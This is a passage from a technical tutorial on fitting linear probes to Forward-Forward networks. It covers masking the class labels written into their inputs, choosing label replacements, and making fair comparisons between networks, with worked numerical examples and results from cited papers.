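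Other ways of examining activations have the same problem. Wu and colleagues measure how similar a layer makes each pair of inputs by tabulating the inner products of their normalised activations. In the two-unit example, without normalisation, the average inner product between two different examples of the same class is 4.25 when their true labels are included and 0.25 when the labels are masked. A table computed from labelled inputs would therefore show strong class structure, nearly all of it due to the labels.

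### The masking procedure

For a frozen network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Find the label-carrying dimensions. The code that prepares the inputs normally shows where they are. To confirm it, write each possible label on the same picture and note which input coordinates change.
2. Store the true labels separately, since the probe still needs them as targets.
3. Set the label-carrying dimensions to zero in every training, validation and test input. Do this after any rescaling of the pixels, so that the first layer really receives zeros.
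4. Run the whole forward pass again and save the new activations. Leave the network's own parameters alone, including any averages that its normalisation layers stored during training.
5. Standardise the activations, fit the probe, choose the penalty and score the probe on the test set as usual, using only the new activations. The means and standard deviations from the labelled activations no longer apply.

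You can check the masking by writing each label in turn on the same picture, masking the label, and running the picture through the network. The activations should be identical at every layer. If they differ, the label is also entering somewhere else. The check is worth the small effort because networks differ a good deal in where the label enters.

Some networks have no label in the input, so there is nothing to mask. One example is FAUST, a variant of Forward-Forward that Gong, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective*. It trains each layer to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes further apart. On CIFAR-10, with three layers of 500 units, FAUST was 55.9% accurate, compared with 46.1% for ordinary Forward-Forward and 57.3% for backpropagation.

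In *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, the number of label pixels depends on the task. A network that learns to recognise which of four rotations was applied to a picture needs four pixels, while a network that learns to recognise how four pieces of a picture were rearranged needs 24, one for each possible order. For colour pictures, the label goes into the first colour channel only.

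Each unit in a convolutional network receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and most patches would contain no part of a label written in one corner. To solve this, *The Trifecta* (Dooms, Tsang and Oramas, 2023) gives the label its own channel. For CIFAR-10, it multiplies the one-hot label by a 10 × 1,024 matrix and arranges the result as a 32 × 32 picture, which becomes a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. The label then occupies 1,024 coordinates, so zeroing only the first ten pixels would remove almost none of it.

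Masking leaves the picture intact when the label has its own coordinates, but if the label overwrites part of the picture, the researcher loses the original values there. In MNIST, those values are part of the black border, so masking restores the original picture. In CIFAR-10, masking replaces ten of the picture's 3,072 numbers with zeros, which is unlikely to matter much.

Whether the label in the input can inflate a probe's score also depends on what the probe predicts. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm* trained one MNIST network to recognise rotations and fitted a linear classifier on its last three layers to predict the digit. If the rotations are random, a rotation label carries no information about the digit, so it can't inflate the score. The classifier reached 76.3%, compared with 96.8% for a network that learned the same task by backpropagation.

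The same study also trained a Forward-Forward network to recognise the digits themselves. The label in this network's input is what the probe should predict, so what the researcher writes there is crucial. The linear classifier reached 93.8% on MNIST, while trying every label and comparing the goodness gave 98.0%. A probe with access to the true labels would probably have scored close to 100%, so the result shows no sign of a leak. A nearly perfect probe on a network that classifies much less well by its own method would be a reason to suspect one.

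### Why fitting and scoring need the same mask

Masking only the test inputs saves time if a researcher already has a probe fitted on labelled activations, but the probe then applies weights fitted with the label present to activations without it. In the two-unit example, the probe still computes $4a_1 + a_2$, but $a_1$ is now just $n_1$. For class +1 the score averages 0.5, still with a standard deviation of 4.12, so the accuracy is $\Phi(0.5/4.12) = \Phi(0.121)$, or 54.8%.

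The layer responds to the data the same way as in the masked comparison that gave 69.1%. The probe's weight for unit 2 is also the same, since the best rule for masked activations is $a_2$ alone. The probe loses the 14 points because it gives unit 1 four times as much weight as unit 2, and unit 1 now contains only noise.

The size of the loss therefore depends on how strongly the label influenced the activations during fitting. The data shift is 0.5 throughout the following table, so the layer always extracts the same information from the data.

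| Label shift | True labels in both sets | Masked in both sets | Fitted with true labels, scored masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 69.1% | 54.8% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 69.1% | 52.5% |

Only the scores with both sets masked stay constant. A researcher who relied on the last column would conclude that the network with a label shift of 4 had learned less from its data than the one with a shift of 1, though both learned the same amount and the mismatch caused the lower score. Ruiz and colleagues found something similar with their robot network, where a probe fitted on familiar scenes failed on altered ones and usually recovered when they refitted it.

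The probe's loss can reveal the problem. Its scores are typically about 4 in size, which the softmax turns into probabilities of around 98%, but only 54.8% of its answers are right. Its average cross-entropy is about 1.55, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always gives each class a probability of one half. A loss much worse than guessing, with accuracy slightly better than guessing, suggests that the fitting and scoring activations don't match.

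Suppose the researcher instead writes a random label on each test example and uses the probe trained with true labels. Half of the examples get the right label, and on these the accuracy is 98.0% as before. The other half get the wrong label. For an example of class +1 with $u = -1$, the score averages −8 + 0.5 = −7.5, and the accuracy is $\Phi(-7.5/4.12)$, or 3.4%. The overall accuracy is the average of these two accuracies, 50.7%.

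This score doesn't measure the representation either, but it does show that the probe relies on the label in the input. The probe's answer matches that label 97.3% of the time and the class of the picture 50.7%. On a real network, counting how often a probe's answer matches a deliberately wrong label is a quick test for a leak.

| Labels in the inputs for fitting | Labels in the inputs for scoring | Accuracy | What determines the score |
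|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 98.0% | Almost entirely the label |
| Masked | Masked | 69.1% | The data |
| True | Masked | 54.8% | The data, with noise from a unit that held the label |
| True | Random | 50.7% | How often the random label happens to be right |

Readers can check these figures by drawing random numbers for $n_1$ and $n_2$. With 10,000 simulated test examples, the measured accuracies should usually fall within one percentage point of those in the table.

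The opposite mistake is to fit on masked activations and score on labelled ones. In this example the probe would still score the correct 69.1%, but only because it ignores unit 1 and the label doesn't affect unit 2. If the label also shifted unit 2 by 0.5, the average of $a_2$ for labelled test examples would be 1 instead of 0.5, and the probe would score $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. Real networks rarely keep the two kinds of information in separate units, so this mistake would normally make the score too high.

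### Zeroing coordinates in stored activations

Running the network again requires the network and its inputs. Someone who has only saved activations may instead want to set the coordinates that encode the label to zero. This gives the right result if those coordinates encode only the label and no other coordinates depend on it.

One such case is a vector that joins a block of features to a label block. *LightTune* (Ali and Penna, 2026) uses Forward-Forward on a mobile phone to adapt a small network that predicts how often blocks of data will arrive with errors. It appends the label to the measurements as a single number and treats the combined vector as the activation of layer zero. Setting the last coordinate, which holds the label, to zero is therefore the same as masking the input, although zero is also a valid label if the classes are numbered from zero. From layer one onwards, the units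 have combined the label with the measurements, so there is no longer a label coordinate to remove.

In the two-unit example, setting $a_1$ to zero in the saved activations gives 69.1%, the same as masking the input. Zeroing $a_1$ works only because the label affects unit 1 and the data's class information affects unit 2. Two small changes to the example show how it can fail.

In the first case, the data shift both units by 0.5. Masking the input now gives $\Phi(\sqrt{0.5})$, or 76.0%, because both units help to identify the class. Deleting unit 1 removes half of that information and gives 69.1%, which is too low.

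Alternatively, the data could stay as they were, and the label could shift unit 2 by 0.5 as well as shifting unit 1 by 2. The correct masked score is again 69.1%. Deleting unit 1 leaves the label's effect on unit 2 in place, so the probe scores 84.1%, which is too high. In a trained network, almost every first-layer unit has some weight on the label pixels, so deleting all the affected units would leave almost nothing to probe.

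Subtracting the label's contribution, instead of deleting whole units, works for the sums that go into the first layer's ReLU but not for the ReLU's outputs. Subtracting $W_u u$ from the sums gives exactly the sums that masking would produce. The outputs can't be corrected this way because the ReLU replaces every negative sum with 0, which discards the sum's value. Suppose the picture contributes 1 to a unit's sum and the label contributes −2. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. Subtracting the label's −2 from this output gives 2, but the unit would have output 1 if the label had been masked.

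Subtracting the average activation of each class would be worse. In the two-unit example, it removes both the label's shift of 2 and the data's shift of 0.5, so no linear probe could do better than chance. It also requires the true label of every test example, which is itself a form of contamination.

Forward-Forward adds another complication because it divides each activation vector by its length before passing it to the next layer. Suppose the label influences only the first of two units in a layer. With one label, the outputs are (3, 4), which become (0.6, 0.8) after division by the length, 5. With another, they are (0, 4), which become (0, 1). The second unit's normalised output changes from 0.8 to 1 even though the label doesn't influence that unit directly. A unit with a label weight of exactly zero can therefore still pass on information about the label.

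Convolutional layers are a partial exception when the label occupies only a corner of the picture. If the label fills the first ten pixels of the top row and each unit in a layer takes a 3 × 3 patch as input, the label can affect only the first two rows and eleven columns of the output. For a 32 × 32 picture, that is 22 of 1,024 positions, and a researcher could delete them from the saved activations. A second such layer spreads the label to 36 positions, and averaging over the whole picture spreads it everywhere. With the extra channel that Dooms and colleagues use, the label can affect every position from the first layer onwards, so it has to be masked at the input.

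### What recent Forward-Forward papers do

Several Forward-Forward papers from 2026 differ in how they evaluate networks trained with labels. Ali and Penna do not need a probe because their network classifies by trying every label.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, leave the label out of the input but use it to decide which group of units processes an example. They evaluate the units by having a language model describe the pictures that activate each unit most strongly. Because the label is not in the input, setting input coordinates to zero would not remove it, and a probe could still recover the class from which units were active.

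The closest match to a label-masked probe is in Yousefiramandi (2026), *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, under the name "label-free probes". The paper examines whether later parts of a Forward-Forward network stop learning because earlier parts have already separated the correct labels from the wrong ones. It compares three ways of training a four-block network on CIFAR-100. They differ in how much the goodness from earlier blocks counts towards a later block's loss.

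In this network, every block receives the label as an extra vector, called a label token, and processes it together with the picture. If only the first block's label were masked, the label would still enter at the other three. For the probes, Yousefiramandi therefore replaced the label token with a neutral one, the average over all the labels, and also repeated the comparison with a token of zeros, which corresponds to the mask described here.

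The probe data also came from outside the training set. Yousefiramandi fitted each probe on 5,000 validation pictures and scored it once on 10,000 test pictures. With the average token, logistic regression on the combined output of all four blocks scored 54.2% to 55.5% across the three training methods. The scores on the last block alone were lower and further apart, from 33.7% to 38.0%.

A different readout of the same networks runs each picture once with each of the 100 labels and records the goodness of each of the four blocks, which gives 400 numbers per picture. The true label can't leak because every label gets the same treatment. A linear classifier on these numbers reached about 67% accuracy for all three methods, 12 points more than the probes on the activations.

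One possible explanation is that the networks learned to judge whether a picture and a label match, and much of this ability does not show when there is no label to compare the picture with. The small fitting set may also have contributed. With 5,000 pictures in 100 classes, there are only 50 per class, which hurts a probe on many activations more than a classifier on goodness values that already correspond to the classes.

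Whether the label was replaced with the average token or with zeros made little difference when the probe used all four blocks. The gap between the best and worst training methods was 1.30 percentage points with the average token and 1.32 with zeros. On the last block, the gap was 4.37 points with the average token and 5.09 with zeros, so the choice of replacement affected how different the networks appeared.

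## What to put in place of the label

Any replacement that doesn't depend on the correct class hides the correct label from the probe. A researcher can set the label pixels to zero, use a neutral label with ten entries of 0.1, write a random label on each picture, or run each picture once with every label and average the activations. These choices produce different activations, and sometimes different scores, because the network trained only on pictures with exactly one label pixel switched on.

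### What the first layer receives

Let $z_0 = W_x x + b$ be the sums that the picture and the bias contribute to the first layer, and let $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$ be the ten columns of $W_u$. Writing label $k$ on the picture changes the sums to $z_0 + w_k$. With zeros they are just $z_0$. With the neutral label they are

$$z_0 + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k = z_0 + \bar{w},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the ten columns. The average over ten labelled copies of the picture is the same:

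$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(z_0 + w_k) = z_0 + \bar{w}.$$

Before the ReLU, one pass with the neutral label therefore gives the same result as averaging ten labelled passes. Replacing the label with zeros leaves out $\bar{w}$. A ReLU unit is active only when its sum is positive, so leaving it out raises the threshold the picture has to reach by the unit's entry in $\bar{w}$, or lowers it if that entry is negative.

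Training doesn't determine $\bar{w}$. The label entries always add up to 1, so adding 5 to all ten of a unit's label weights and subtracting 5 from its bias leaves its output unchanged for every labelled picture. Two networks can behave identically throughout training and still give different activations when zeros replace the label. The other three replacements avoid this problem because their entries also add up to 1.

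This ambiguity usually has little effect with plain gradient descent. The gradient for the bias is the sum of the gradients for the ten label weights, so training moves the bias ten times as far as $\bar{w}$. The ratio doesn't hold for Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* used Adam and found first-layer weights between −14.36 and 18.19, with a sharp spike at the label pixels. In a comparable network trained by backpropagation, the weights ranged from −0.67 to 0.43. Large label weights may not have a large mean, since positive and negative ones can cancel, but anyone with the network can calculate $\bar{w}$ directly.

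### After the ReLU

For example, a unit with a weight of 8 on the label pixel for 3 and −2 on each of the other nine label pixels has an entry of −1 in $\bar{w}$. Its output depends on the replacement as follows.

| Sum from picture and bias | Zeros | Neutral label | Average over ten labels | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 7 or 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 8.5 or 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 or 1 |

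In the last row, the unit is active with every label, so the neutral label matches the average. In the first two rows, it is active only with the label 3, and the neutral label switches it off for both pictures, while the average distinguishes them. Because the ReLU is convex, the average output is never lower than the output for the neutral label.

The average can't leak the true label, because every picture gets the same ten labels. It also lets the probe use some of the unit's response to a matching label, which a neutral label may never trigger.

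A random label gives the same output on average, but with a lot of noise. In the second row, the output is 8.5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 2.55, three times its mean. In the two-unit example, with the data shifting both units by 0.5, the noise from a random label would reduce the best linear probe's accuracy from 76.0% to about 71%. Averaging the activations over $m$ random labels divides the noise variance by $m$.

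The random label must come from all ten classes, including the correct one. The code that prepares negative examples picks a random *wrong* label, so a probe could rule out that class and score 11.1% instead of 10% without any information from the picture, or 100% if there were only two classes.

Normalisation between layers spreads the effect of a replacement, like that of the label itself, to units that have no label weights. Suppose three units respond only to the picture, with outputs 1, 2 and 2, and a fourth outputs 4 when a certain label is present. The vector of outputs has length 5, so the next layer receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 from the first three units. If zeros replace the label, the fourth unit's output falls to 0 and the length to 3, so the next layer receives 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67 from the same three units. Its biases haven't changed, so some of its units may switch on or off. The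 neutral label helps little here, because even if the fourth unit still outputs 0.4, the next layer receives 0.33, 0.66 and 0.66 from the other three.

Dooms and colleagues instead use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature with averages collected during training, so a large response to the label doesn't shrink the other features. However, the stored averages come from labelled pictures and may not suit masked ones.

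Normalisation also affects how to average over labels. The researcher should run all ten copies through the network and average at the layer being probed. Averaging at the first layer would give the deeper layers another kind of input that never occurred in training.

### The cost in forward passes

Zeros, a neutral label and a single random label each take one forward pass per picture. Averaging takes one pass per class. Aminifar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LightFF*, give cost formulas for the two ways of classifying with a Forward-Forward network. For $M$ classes and $N$ layers, the costs are

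$$C_{\text{one pass}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i^a + C_N^s, \qquad C_{\text{every label}} = M\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(C_i^a + C_i^g\right),$$

where $C_i^a$ is the cost of computing layer $i$'s activation, $C_i^g$ that of its goodness and $C_N^s$ that of the softmax readout.

For MNIST and four layers of 2,000 units, one pass takes 784 × 2,000 + 3 × 2,000 × 2,000, or about 13.6 million multiplications. A softmax on the last three layers adds 60,000. Ten passes take 136 million, although computing the picture's contribution to the first layer only once saves about a tenth of that. Averaging is practical for ten classes because a researcher needs to save the activations only once. For ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes, averaging would take 1,000 passes per picture.

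### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained only on one-hot labels has never received ten zeros or ten entries of 0.1. It may score poorly with either replacement because the input is unfamiliar, even if it represents normal pictures well. Random labels and averages over all labels avoid this problem because every pass uses a label from training. Dooms and colleagues report that a random label worked slightly better than the neutral one in limited experiments, but they don't give figures. One would expect this result if unfamiliar input did more harm than the noise from a random label.

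The best check is to fit and score a separate probe for each replacement, using the same pictures and the same split. Similar scores suggest the choice doesn't matter much for that layer. If zeros do worse than the neutral label, the likely cause is the missing $\bar{w}$. If the neutral label does worse than a random one, despite the noise a random label adds, then probably either the input is unfamiliar or the neutral label switches off useful units. A high score for the average alone is harder to interpret, since the average also contains responses to matching labels.

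Small differences in score can be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test pictures, the probe with zeros classifies 100 correctly that the probe with the neutral label gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 150. The scores then differ by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{250}/10{,}000$, or 0.16 points. The check is worth repeating at each layer, because in Yousefiramandi's experiment the choice between zeros and an average token mattered more for the last block than for all four together.

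Counting the active units in each layer with and without the label also helps. If 200 units are typically active for labelled pictures and only 20 for masked ones, the probe has far fewer active units to learn from. This could easily happen, since Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* that only a small, class-specific group of units responds to each picture. They illustrate these groups with correctly labelled pictures, so it would be interesting to see how many of the groups still appear when the label is replaced.

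### Hinton's single-pass classifier

The neutral label comes from Hinton's original Forward-Forward paper, which uses it for the single-pass method, with a softmax layer on all hidden layers except the first. Hinton says this method is quick but less accurate than trying every label, and Gong and colleagues also mention its lower accuracy in their paper on FAUST.

Aminifar and colleagues say that Hinton's softmax was learned during the training phase, but not what label its inputs carried. Fitting it on correctly labelled pictures and using it on neutrally labelled ones would create the same mismatch as masking only the test set. The arrangement to copy is the one they used for their own version, which has a softmax layer after every hidden layer. They first trained the hidden layers and then fitted the softmax layers on training pictures with neutral labels.

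Dooms and colleagues also found the neutral-label readout unstable and less accurate than trying every label. They tried freezing the rest of the network, using wrong labels instead of neutral ones, lowering the learning rate and adding layers to the classifier, but none of these changes solved the problem. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, however, found that on MNIST a single-layer readout worked better than trying every label, and its reported error of 1.37% comes from the readout.

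Several papers give figures for both methods. *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* (Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) compares them on MNIST, using labels that cover the whole image.

| Study | Data and network | Test error, readout | Test error, every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminifar and colleagues | MNIST, four plain layers | 1.53% | 1.51% |
| Ortiz Torres and colleagues | MNIST, plain | 8.0% | 7.2% |
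| Ortiz Torres and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Scodellaro and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 1.00% | 0.84% |
| Aminifar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, four plain layers | 47.78% | 50.65% |
| Ortiz Torres and colleagues | CIFAR-10, plain | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Ortiz Torres and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 44.3% | 48.3% |

On MNIST the two methods perform similarly, and neither is consistently better. On CIFAR-10 the readout is better in all three comparisons, by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Aminifar and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two to six layers, and the readout was better every time, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. It was also better at every depth when they classified recordings of brain activity to detect epileptic seizures, though by less than two points. On heartbeat recordings, neither method was consistently better.

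The softmax readout's better results don't prove that the neutral label is harmless, because the readout could do better even if the label had damaged the activations. Adding up the goodness gives every unit the same weight, whereas a softmax on three layers of 2,000 units learns 60,000 weights from the class labels. Because of this extra training, Hinton's warning about accuracy also doesn't have to hold for every dataset.

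Ortiz Torres and colleagues also trained improved convolutional networks that assign groups of channels to the classes instead of writing a label on the picture. On CIFAR-10, the readout had slightly higher error than classification by goodness (18.8% against 18.2%), even though there was no label to replace. A gap between the two methods therefore does not reliably measure the damage a replacement causes. Comparing probes with different replacements is a more direct test.

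### Pixels under the label

Unlike MNIST pictures, CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border to hold the label. Tosato and colleagues blacked out the label pixels before writing the label, in both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, so the original values never reached the network. A comparison network trained by backpropagation should therefore get pictures with the same pixels blacked out, in training and when the researcher fits the probe, or it will receive slightly more of each picture. Replacing the label with zeros is convenient because it makes the pictures for the two networks identical.

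Restoring the original pixels for the probe would be a mistake, because the first layer would multiply them by the label weights, which are often large. If the ten pixels were all 0.5, they would add $5\bar{w}$ to the sums instead of the neutral label's $\bar{w}$.

The neutral label also has to be scaled to match the labels used in training. Tosato and colleagues set the label pixel to the highest value elsewhere in the picture. If that value is 0.8, each of the ten neutral entries should be 0.08. For a network trained with label pixels at 255, each entry should be 25.5.

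### Labels that cover the whole picture

Convolutional networks often need a label that covers the whole picture, and the mask then has to remove the entire pattern. Scodellaro and colleagues used two kinds of whole-picture label. One is a pattern of grey waves with a different frequency, phase and orientation for each class. The other changes the shapes in the picture in a different way for each class.

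The waves that encode the label are added to the picture pixel by pixel, and the sum is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting the waves from the finished picture doesn't remove the label completely, because the rescaling also depends on the label. Take a picture with three pixels, (0, 0.5, 1). If label A adds (0.4, 0, 0.4), the sum is (0.4, 0.5, 1.4), which becomes (0, 0.1, 1) after rescaling. Subtracting label A's pattern leaves (−0.4, 0.1, 0.6). If label B adds (0, 0.4, 0), the sum is (0, 0.9, 1), which rescaling doesn't change, so subtracting label B's pattern restores the original picture. A probe could use the difference between the two results to identify the label.

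The safe way is to use the original pictures without the waves. The picture then has more contrast than in training, where the waves supplied 35% of the intensity in the best MNIST network. For a neutral label, the researcher can add the average of all the wave patterns before rescaling. Because convolution is linear, this would again match the average of the labelled sums in the first layer if the rescaling were the same for every label, but it isn't, so the match is only approximate.

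When the label is a change of shape, there is no pattern to subtract. The unaltered picture is the equivalent of zeros, and a random label means applying the changes for a random class. Averaging the ten altered pictures would produce a blur that looks like none of them, so it is better to run them separately and average the activations.

A researcher can set all 1,024 values in the label channel of Dooms and colleagues to zero, or can use a neutral label by multiplying a vector of ten entries of 0.1 by the matrix that encodes the labels. If the matrix entries are random and independent with a standard deviation of 1, the resulting pattern has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it is fainter than a normal label but not blank. Batch normalisation before the first convolution can also change a channel of zeros. If the stored mean is $\mu$ and the stored standard deviation is $\sigma$, each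 zero becomes $-\mu/\sigma$, so the researcher should check what the convolution receives.

The design of the label can also change what the network learns. On CIFAR-10, Scodellaro and colleagues reached 60.9% accuracy with waves as labels and 68.6% with changes of shape. They suggest that the network used the simple waves as a shortcut for telling positive examples from negative ones, so training did little to make the deeper layers learn about the pictures. But the waves alone can't separate the two, because the network has to judge whether the label matches the picture. Probing each layer of both networks on the original pictures, without waves or changes of shape, would show whether the deeper layers extract less from the picture when the labels are waves.

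## Making the comparison between networks fair

When two networks get different probe scores, the difference can come from the networks or from the probing method. Each choice in the table below can change which network scores higher. Researchers should make the same choices for both networks where they can and report any differences they can't avoid.

| Choice | What to do | How it can reverse a ranking |
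|---|---|---|
| Examples | Use the same pictures for fitting, validation and testing | Fitting on the training set puts a network that memorises at a disadvantage |
| Masking | Use the same replacement for the label throughout | A visible label rewards strong label weights instead of good features |
| Layer | Probe every layer, or join the same layers in both networks | One network may hold class information only in its last layer, the other in all of them |
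| Pooling | Pool both networks' activations in the same way | Averaging over the picture erases information that depends on position |
| Width | Give the probe equally many activations, or report the numbers | A wider layer offers more features and needs more examples |
| Scaling | Standardise each unit | A penalty hits small activations harder |
| Probe type | Use the same probe, and ideally a second type as a check | Some networks learn features that suit one type of probe |
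| Regularisation | Search the same range with the same number of trials | A poor penalty can cost one network more than the other |
| Training runs | Train each network several times | A single run may be lucky |

### Layers, pooling and width

Networks of different depths have no natural pairs of layers to compare. A researcher can plot the scores of all the layers, compare the best layer of each network (chosen on validation pictures), or join the activations of several layers into one long vector.

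For their ResNets, Wu and colleagues took activations after the first convolution and after each of the four stages, and averaged each channel over the image. They joined these averages into 64 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 1,024 inputs for one linear classifier.

The ranking of three local methods, which give each block of layers its own classifier, depended on whether they were scored with their own classifiers or with a joint linear readout. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes, the 108-layer network trained with Scalable Forward-Forward scored 58.5% with its own classifier, against 55.5% for Distance-Forward and 54.9% for local cross-entropy. With the joint linear readout, all three scored between 55.3% and 55.9%, and Scalable Forward-Forward was marginally last. A likely reason is that its own classifier averages predictions from all 53 blocks, while the readout uses activations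 from only five points.

Pooling can also make the comparison unfair. A 6 has a closed loop at the bottom and a 9 has one at the top. Suppose a network has one channel that responds to loops anywhere. A probe could tell the digits apart by where the channel is active, but the channel's average over the picture is the same for both. If another network had separate channels for high and low loops, a probe could still tell the digits apart after averaging.

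A ResNet trained by backpropagation normally averages each channel over the image before its own classifier, so training puts class information into those averages. Forward-Forward doesn't necessarily do this, so average pooling may favour backpropagation. Averaging over each quarter of the image separately would keep some information about position and show whether pooling affects the comparison.

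*HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) gives an example of a ranking that depends on width. Its 17-layer Forward-Forward network, which divides its channels into one group per class, reached 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was better than a standard ResNet-20 trained by backpropagation, but worse than a wider ResNet-20 with as many parameters as the Forward-Forward network.

Width affects the accuracy of probes as well as that of the networks themselves. To compare layers of 2,000 and 500 units, a researcher can choose 500 of the 2,000 at random, fit a probe to them, and average the scores over several random choices. This removes the advantage of having more features, but it also removes information that the wider layer does provide, so it is worth reporting both this average and the score from all 2,000 units.

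### Scaling and the type of probe

Suppose one network's activations are $c$ times smaller than another's but otherwise identical. Its probe then needs weights $c$ times larger to make the same predictions, so a penalty on the squared weights becomes $c^2$ times larger.

The scale of the activations can easily differ with Forward-Forward, because authors write the normalisation between layers in different ways. Dividing a vector of 2,000 activations by its length leaves a typical size of $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.022. Yao and colleagues give a formula for the original method that divides by the root mean square instead, which leaves a typical size of 1. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty would be 2,000 times heavier for the first version, although both contain the same information. Standardising the units removes the difference. If the best $\lambda$ lies at the end of the range, the researcher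 should extend the range for both networks.

Standardising can't remove the difference between activations taken before the network's own normalisation and those taken after it. In the network of Yao and colleagues, the goodness of a class is the average activation of its group of channels. Normalisation subtracts this average from the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, a group with outputs (2, 4, 2, 4) has goodness 3, and one with outputs (0, 2, 0, 2) has goodness 1, but both become (−1, 1, −1, 1).

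A linear probe on the activations before normalisation can reproduce the layer's goodness exactly, since an average is a weighted sum. After normalisation every group averages zero, so the probe can use only the pattern within the groups. Yao and colleagues argue that ordinary Forward-Forward training does not constrain this pattern. They add a second loss that brings the normalised features of same-class images closer together, which should particularly help a probe placed after the normalisation.

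Other methods train a layer for what a linear probe measures. In Mono-Forward, Gong and colleagues replace a layer's goodness with one score per class. They multiply the activations by a matrix to get the scores, and train the layer to reduce the scores' cross-entropy loss. This is a linear probe without a bias, except that its errors also change the layer's weights. The original goodness is a sum of squares, which a linear probe can't compute. A linear probe therefore suits Mono-Forward better than it suits a network trained on the original goodness, and high probe accuracy partly reflects this match.

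Yousefiramandi shows how much the choice of probe and scaling can together affect a comparison. He uses three training methods for CIFAR-100. The "no history" method ignores the goodness from earlier blocks, the "cumulative" method adds it with a weight of 0.7, and the "gated" method uses less of it for pictures that are easy for earlier blocks. Most of the probes below use the 400 goodness values obtained by trying every label. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the weights. The nearest-neighbour probe uses the labels of the ten fitted examples whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

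| What the probe reads | Probe | No history | Gated | Cumulative | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised goodness | Ridge | 67.05% | 67.10% | 67.11% | 0.05 |
| Normalised goodness | Logistic | 66.48% | 66.28% | 65.91% | 0.58 |
| Normalised goodness | Nearest neighbours | 59.34% | 60.81% | 60.18% | 1.47 |
| Raw goodness | Logistic | 61.83% | 62.31% | 62.17% | 0.49 |
| Raw goodness | Nearest neighbours | 39.68% | 46.80% | 48.25% | 8.58 |
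| Last block's goodness | Logistic | 47.40% | 54.74% | 55.80% | 8.40 |
| Last block's activations | Logistic | 38.04% | 36.58% | 33.67% | 4.37 |

The scores are averages over three seeds, and the gaps are calculated from the unrounded figures. The same networks differ by 0.05 points with one probe and by 8.58 with another. Neither nearest neighbours nor raw values alone explains the larger gap, because the gap is only 1.47 points with nearest neighbours on normalised goodness and 0.49 with the logistic probe on raw values.

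This is probably because a logistic probe can give a small weight to a block with large values, while nearest neighbours use the values as they are. In the no-history networks, the last block separates correct from wrong labels by a much larger margin than in the cumulative ones (4.78 against 0.96 at the end of training), but the table shows that its goodness predicts the class less accurately. This less accurate block may dominate comparisons between pictures that use the raw values.

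The last two rows rank the three networks in opposite orders. The cumulative network is the best by the last block's goodness and the worst by that block's activations. Both rankings are correct, because the goodness values describe how the block responds to each possible label, whereas the activations come from a pass with a neutral label.

### Baselines

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what a probe could achieve without any network training. Two baselines help, and both need the same examples, mask and penalty search as the main comparison.

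One baseline is a linear classifier fitted to the raw pixels, which usually reaches about 92% on MNIST and about 40% on CIFAR-10. The other is a probe on an untrained network of the same shape, repeated with several sets of random weights. If this network uses batch normalisation, the researcher should first run some training pictures through it to set the stored averages, or the activations may have an unsuitable scale.

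Wu and colleagues trained ResNets with five goodness-based Forward-Forward methods that include the label in the input. With the joint linear readout, the 20 networks scored between 67.6% and 91.4% on MNIST, all below a typical linear classifier on the pixels. On CIFAR-10, they scored between 29.3% and 42.0%, roughly the level of raw pixels or worse.

If the readout scores lower than the pixel classifier, that doesn't prove that training made the pictures harder to classify. The readout receives only channel averages, while the pixel classifier receives every pixel in its position. An untrained ResNet with the same five averages would be a fairer baseline.

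The untrained baseline also shows how much of a network's score comes from training and how much from its architecture. Suppose network A scores 70% untrained and 80% trained, while network B scores 50% and 75%. A has the more readable representation after training, but B gained 25 points from training and A only 10. A claim about the learning rule should be based on the gain, preferably with both learning rules applied to the same architecture. Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments with wrong labels show that the gain can be negative.

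### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks as a baseline for the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from that word's activation in the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by learning each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

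| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

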